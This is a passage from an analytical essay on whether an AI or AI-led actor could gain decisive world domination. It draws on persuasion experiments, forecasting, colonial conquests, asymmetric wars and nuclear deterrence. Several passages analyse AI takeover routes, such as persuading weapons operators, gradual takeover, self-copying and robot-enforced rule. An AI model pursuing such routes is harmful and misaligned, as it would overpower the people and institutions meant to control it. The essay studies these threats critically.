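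The researchers tried to give the human debaters a fair chance. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the ten topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
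| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

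The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI was held to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

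This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI was no better than trained people once it had to work at their pace. But they also think that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and in a text conversation it accounted for all of the AI's advantage. An actor trying to win support would have no reason to slow its AI down.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to talk with an AI, and the lasting 1.9 points turned into votes one for one, the vote would shift by about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the effect turns into votes at that rate. A shift of that size would have been far more than enough to change the result in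 Florida in 2000, but it would change few other elections. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, which the researchers name as a question for future work.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation.

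None of these experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, which concerns people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. Getting an engineer to hand over passwords, or a general to disobey orders, would take a different kind of influence. An AI system might also have to persuade people who know and trust one another, whereas participants in these experiments talked to strangers. But it would need to persuade only a few people, and could choose them from millions.

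If both sides in a campaign have the same AI, its advantage over human persuaders gives neither side an edge. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. That power would come from owning the AI rather than from using it more skilfully.

### A test over longer horizons

The forecasting contests so far cover months, but the growth race would take an actor between about two and seven years. The questions in the spring contest resolved between January and May, and the autumn Cup that Metaculus (2026) is running lasts from 28 August to 1 January. A fair test would ask the same kind of question over several time spans, such as whether a particular government will still be in office in three months, one year, three years and seven years, and compare how fast AI and human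 accuracy declines. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that any AI lead should shrink as the time span grows. If the lead held steady at three years, their case for human leaders would be much weaker.

The human side should be trained teams with ordinary AI tools, since Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, make their claims about people who have such help. The test would also need many more questions. Scores in Metaculus's spring contest varied so much between questions that it would take about 800 questions, rather than 99, to tell a true gap of 1.25 points from zero. A test on long-range political questions would probably need even more, because a single war can decide dozens of them.

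To avoid waiting seven years for the answer, companies can test an AI on past events by showing it only the information available at the time. They can't test people this way because people remember what happened. However, a model may also have learned the outcome during training, which would make it look much better than it is.

A planner needs to forecast what will happen if they do one thing rather than another, which is harder than the forecasting any of these contests require. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on these questions and are preparing a better test.

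The other missing element is an opponent who responds. Researchers could let an AI-led team and a human-led team with AI tools run rival firms or governments in a simulation, and vary the number of rounds. Suppose the AI-led team won 55% of one-round contests. If its advantage added up as the gambler's does, it would win about 84% of 100-round contests. If it still won only about 55%, either early luck was deciding the later rounds or the human-led team was learning to cancel the advantage. A simulation would leave out much of real politics, but it could show whether small advantages accumulate against people trying to stop them.

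## Whether material superiority gives control over others

An actor with enough factories and robots may not need to be better than its rivals at politics or war. With a hundred times as many drones, it might win even if it uses them badly. Whether such a lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on what the actor wants to do to its rivals. It could destroy them, rule them or outgrow them, and each aim requires a different amount of prediction.

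An attacker trying to destroy a rival's forces has to know where the rival's weapons are today and be nearly certain that the attack will work, because it won't get a second try. It doesn't need to forecast the rival's politics a year ahead, because the attack might take only hours. Ruling a country takes decades, and nobody can forecast a country's politics that far ahead. But a ruler can correct mistakes if it keeps finding out who is plotting against it and has the strength to respond. To outgrow the rest of the world, an actor needs only a rough forecast of its own growth, plus several years in which nobody stops it.

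Since a decisive strategic advantage must allow complete world domination, an actor would usually need more than one kind of superiority. Someone who destroyed every rival army would still have to govern the survivors. A country that produced 95% of the world's output could lose its capital city to a rival's missiles.

### A few hundred Spaniards

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. A little over two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. In an essay for AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a small AI system could take over the world without an enormous advantage.

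Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons explain the victories by themselves. Steel, horses and guns helped in every fight, but gunpowder was scarce and the Aztecs could still kill a man in armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of conquest. Cortés recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule, and at the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

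Many readers thought the essay underrated disease. In Peru, an epidemic had already killed an emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fought his way out of their capital, and that it killed his allies as well. He also pointed to Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who, without help from disease, had seized ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. But Afonso wanted only the ports and left the empires behind them alone.

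So politics explains much of the Spanish victory in Mexico, but Cortés can't have had a long plan. He landed knowing almost nothing about the country, and during the campaign the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés surprised it, beat it and added the survivors to his own army. This looks like feedback control by someone who adjusted quickly. It supports the view that people can win in chaotic domains without long forecasts, but gives little support to the view that decisive advantage can come mainly from engineering.

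The conquerors had some failures, though Kokotajlo argues that they had few and that he therefore hasn't picked out the lucky cases. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated, took about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive. The Spaniards also never subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture. The Aztec and Inca empires probably fell quickly in part because each had a central government that a small group could seize. Even so, Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control of the Inca lands to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

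An AI system much smarter than Cortés might use his methods more successfully, and modern states have central governments it could seize. But the Aztec emperor had never heard of anyone like Cortés, whereas for a century people have been writing about machines that betray their makers.

### Omdurman, Kuwait and Baghdad

The gap in weapons was much larger at the battle of Omdurman in 1898. About 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener met roughly 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan, outside his capital. Kitchener's engineers had built a railway across the desert to supply the army, which had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats. The Khalifa's men attacked over open ground in daylight. More than 10,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side.

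Nearly half of Kitchener's dead at Omdurman were killed when a cavalry regiment charged what seemed to be a small group and found a much larger force hidden in a dry watercourse. This mistake did not change the result. In Dewar and colleagues' simulated battles, small changes also stopped affecting the outcome once one army was strong enough. After the battle, Britain governed Sudan jointly with Egypt until 1956, so in this case the side that could destroy its opponent's army went on to rule the country.

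Britain had a much smaller advantage in weapons a year after Omdurman, when it went to war with two small Boer republics in southern Africa. The republics had bought much of the weaponry the Khalifa had lacked, including modern German rifles. Britain needed more than two and a half years to win and lost about 22,000 soldiers, mostly to disease.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have a far greater advantage than Kitchener had. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that billions of highly capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence emerges, and that it might struggle against other intelligent beings determined to stop anyone from taking over. Whether the war looked like Omdurman or the Boer War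 would then depend on how many of those agents worked for the defenders and how far they lagged behind the superintelligence.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts published forecasts of American losses in a war to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a model of combat to estimate between about 3,300 and 16,000 American casualties. The political scientist John Mearsheimer expected a quick victory with fewer than 1,000 American deaths. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and combat in the whole war killed 148 Americans and wounded 467. Epstein's lowest estimate was more than five times the actual total of 615 casualties.

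Both men expected the United States to win, so an error about the cost did no harm. Forecasts can also overestimate the stronger side. In February 2022, American officials thought Russia might take Kyiv within days, but the Russian troops around the city withdrew about five weeks later. A planner with a large material lead can probably name the likely winner of a conventional war, but has much less reason to trust forecasts of its cost or end date.

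The two Iraq wars also show the difference between destroying an army and ruling a country. In 1991 the United States defeated Iraq's army but didn't try to rule the country, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When it invaded in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and lost about 140 soldiers. Over the next eight years, while it tried to build and defend a new government, more than 4,000 Americans died there. Insurgents who looked like civilians until they attacked did most of the killing, so better tanks and aircraft were of limited use. A larger gap in weapons would make a battle like the one in 1991 even easier to win, but the occupiers lacked information about who would attack them.

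### Wars that the stronger side lost

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted how often much stronger countries win wars, first in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) and then in a 2005 book with the same title. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces and looked at wars in which one side's figure was at least ten times the other's. The table gives the book's results.

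| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The stronger side won 71.5% of the time over the whole period, but no more than about half the time in the last half-century.

The gap in these wars can be smaller than it sounds. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers counts as ten times as strong, because the measure multiplies the two numbers. Arreguín-Toft also leaves out technology, which he treats as a multiplier of power. So the table gives little direct evidence about an actor with a hundred times its rivals' output. But the United States lost long wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban in Afghanistan, despite an overwhelming technical lead in both.

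The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that such defeats happen because the weaker side fights for its survival while the stronger side doesn't, so a long war wears out the stronger side's public or elites until they force a withdrawal. Arreguín-Toft thinks this explains some wars and not others. Strong states often persuade themselves that their survival is at stake when it isn't, as Britain did over southern Africa, which it saw as the key to protecting India. Mack's argument also can't explain why stronger sides have lost more often over time, since the gap in power stayed about the same.

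Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. When both sides fight conventional battles, or both avoid them and attack the other's will to fight, the stronger side wins about 76% of the time. When one side fights conventionally and the other does not, the stronger side wins about 37% of the time. The Khalifa lost at Omdurman partly because he fought the kind of battle that suited Kitchener's guns. Guerrillas avoid such battles, which makes the stronger side's extra weapons much less useful and gives its public time to tire of the war.

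A weaker side that "wins" in these data usually just outlasts an army that goes home. North Vietnam, for example, gained no power over the United States. But an actor that wants complete domination would fail if it were driven out of even a few countries. The stronger side's aims also matter. *How the Strong Lose Wars*, a study of unequal wars between 1990 and 2008, separates wars in which the stronger side wanted to transform the loser from those in which it had more limited goals.

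This record may tell us less about an actor with millions of robots, because several of the reasons why stronger sides gave up would weaken or disappear. Destroyed robots leave no families to protest against a war, and an AI system needn't answer to voters. Some of the limits were moral. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, concluded that the United States could break North Vietnam's will only by something close to genocide, and his government was not prepared to go that far. A ruler without that scruple could do much that Washington wouldn't, although killing a population is a different aim from ruling it.

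Guerrillas also depend on hiding among civilians. Amodei thinks it may be possible to take over a country with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, and a system that could listen to every conversation would at least make hiding much harder. But surveillance isn't always enough. East Germany's secret police had around 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, and the state still collapsed in 1989, partly because the people in charge of its forces in Leipzig were reluctant to shoot at the crowds. Robots under central control would remove that obstacle. Nobody has yet tried to rule a hostile country mainly with robots, so we can only guess whether surveillance and obedient robots together would reverse the trend in Arreguín-Toft's table.

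### A monopoly that brought no domination

From 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it produced a larger share of the world's goods than any country has since. It still did not dominate the world. The Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

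The American monopoly on nuclear weapons gave the United States less power than it seems to in hindsight. The country had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. That was enough to burn many cities but probably not to defeat the Soviet army, which could have advanced into western Europe in reply, and certainly not to govern Russia. The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one the following month.

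Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, emphasise a different reason. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. If that is right, the case is evidence about governments and much weaker evidence about a rogue AI system, which might have no such reluctance. The case also can't show that domination would have failed, because the Americans never attempted it.

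Economic superiority has brought even less control over countries with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on anything it cares about deeply. Winter-Levy argues that once both sides can destroy each other's cities, the side more willing to risk nuclear war wins a dispute, and that this is often the side with more at stake.

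Outgrowing rivals is therefore the easiest of the three aims to plan, but it gives the least control over them, at least while they can retaliate. An actor content with most of the world's output might not mind, but one that wanted domination would have to use its wealth to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate.

### Taking away the power to retaliate

A country deters a nuclear attack by ensuring that enough of its own weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, a capability strategists call a secure second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could defeat it: destroying every weapon at once, cutting the links between the other side's leaders and their weapons, or shooting down whatever the other side launches in reply.

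Some analysts thought the nuclear balance was shifting towards attackers even without advanced AI. Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, usually in concrete silos, or by hiding them in submarines and on trucks. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that more accurate missiles have undermined hardening and better sensors have undermined hiding, so nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for the claim as it applied to American submarines.

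Submarines are the hardest part of the problem because they are difficult to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake. The United States was quite good at following Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all.

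*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that engineering could defeat nuclear deterrence. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for whichever country has the lead. That country could then afford many radar satellites to find missile trucks and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which he thinks would reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands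 and make a leader more willing to order the attack.

Pimpale's own evidence makes the tenfold figure doubtful. At the two satellite launch companies he looks at, research and development takes between 28% and 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require the remaining cost of materials, components and assembly to drop by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that much of this remaining cost also pays for thinking, since a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That may be true of a sensor made in small numbers, but it seems less likely for thousands of identical interceptors.

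However, an actor that had outgrown its rivals could win the spending race even if costs did not fall. If each interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, a country with more than ten times the money can afford to match every missile. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is already discussing a defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. Outgrowing rivals and destroying them are therefore connected, because an actor with a big enough economy could try to buy enough defences to stop a small arsenal.

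Defenders would have some cheap responses. They could drape nets over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of submarines underwater. Each missile can also release decoys along with its warhead. If the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000 but a convincing decoy cost $10,000, spending would again favour the side with the missiles by ten to one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may do more for deception than detection and so help deterrence hold. But Pimpale's point about cost applies to silos and submarines, which a lagging country would have to build at the old prices.

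The links between leaders and weapons may be more vulnerable to AI, because cutting them depends partly on hacking. Winter-Levy calls this the most uncertain part of the problem. But several countries have prepared for losing these links. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

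Winter-Levy accepts that a dangerous window opens whenever an AI lead turns into military advantage faster than the other side can adapt. Rivals would see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond, but they might not notice that AI had suddenly become much better at interpreting data their opponent was already collecting. Such an improvement is an attacker's best hope of surprise, but it helps only with finding weapons.

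Amodei worries that an attacker could get around nuclear deterrence. An AI might influence the people who operate the weapons, or take over a country so gradually that there is never a clear moment to retaliate. An attacker might also use swarms of drones and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war to stop them. Amodei admits that all of these routes may be infeasible. The gradual route also relies on persuasion and politics, so its success would not show that engineering alone is enough.

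### Why nobody can rehearse it

A submarine has a definite location, and it is hard to find because data is missing and an opponent is hiding it. Better sensors or analysts can therefore help find it, but they would not help forecast next month's weather. In this sense, whether someone could disarm a nuclear power is an engineering question. But engineers usually succeed by building something, watching it fail and trying again, and the first full test of a plan to disarm a nuclear power would be an actual war.

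Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten about 60% of the time. To be 99% sure of sinking them all, it would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each one. The chances probably aren't independent, since a method that finds one submarine might well find all of them. That would help the attacker if the method worked, but the rival might discover the trace that gave its submarines away and remove it from the whole fleet.

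A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If 100 warheads survive and the defence stops each with 99% probability, the chance that none lands is about 37%. For the attacker to be 99% sure of losing no cities, the defence would have to stop each warhead with 99.99% probability. Testing can't establish a rate that high, because 20 successes in 20 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of 86%, and ruling out anything worse than 99.99% would take about 30,000 successes in a row. America's defence against long-range missiles has hit its target in a little over half of its tests since 1999, and those tests did not involve an enemy launching hundreds of missiles with decoys that nobody had seen before.

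An attacker can rehearse some parts of the attack. Its navy can practice by hunting its own submarines, and it can follow a rival's boats in peacetime and check its guesses when they return to port. But it can't check how the rival's submarines would behave in a crisis, or test an attack on the rival's communications, because a test might look like the start of a real attack. For these, the attacker has to rely on models of systems that the rival works hard to keep secret.

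The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some idea of how leaders treat such odds. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the missiles in Cuba were few and close to American airfields. General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had around a hundred smaller nuclear weapons that might have been used against an invasion.

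This is why some strategists think even a vulnerable arsenal deters. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls them the field's optimists because they expect a small chance of retaliation to be enough. The opposing view, which has long influenced American policy, is that losing 20 cities is far worse than losing two, so a strike that would destroy most of an arsenal is worth preparing. Neither loss would necessarily deter an AI system that kept copies of itself in many places and didn't care about the people in the cities. But it would still need the factories and power stations that the missiles could hit, and it would have to gain control of one arsenal before it could attack another.

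A superintelligence might trust its models more than Kennedy trusted Taylor, and might be right to. It could be so far ahead of its rivals that it finds a previously unimagined way to disable their weapons. The American nuclear monopoly and the Cuban crisis can't rule this out, because in both cases the two sides knew roughly what kinds of weapons existed. They do suggest that an attacker's confidence would have to rest on calculation, and that it could lose everything it had built if it made a mistake.

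### What would settle the question

Navies could provide the best evidence on deterrence, though they would probably keep it secret. A navy could give an AI system access to all its sensors and test how often the system located the navy's own submarines while their crews did everything they could to mislead it. If the system kept losing track of a submarine for hours at a time, even the most advanced AI would have little chance of carrying out a disarming strike soon. If it followed every submarine for months, nuclear-armed states would have good reason to worry. Outsiders might learn something from what governments did next, such as building many more submarines or letting commanders launch without orders. These steps would make accidental war more likely even if nobody ever found a way to disarm a rival.

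Whether AI makes a population easier to rule will be harder to test. Arreguín-Toft's data could be extended to wars in which the stronger side uses AI surveillance and robots. If the stronger side's success rate rose from 49% back to 80%, about 20 such wars would be enough to show the change was not luck. If these wars were as frequent as those of the late twentieth century, that would take more than 20 years, and the wars would differ in many other ways. A quicker sign would be an occupation in which a few thousand people with robots kept control of a country that had previously taken a hundred thousand soldiers to control, without killing or expelling much of the population.

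The growth race could also test, without a war, whether wealth gives control over others. If AI quickly raised one country's share of world output, its nuclear-armed rivals would either start to concede things they had always refused to discuss, such as territory, or keep refusing, as North Korea does. If they conceded before the richer country could stop their missiles, that would mean wealth alone gives more control than the record so far suggests.
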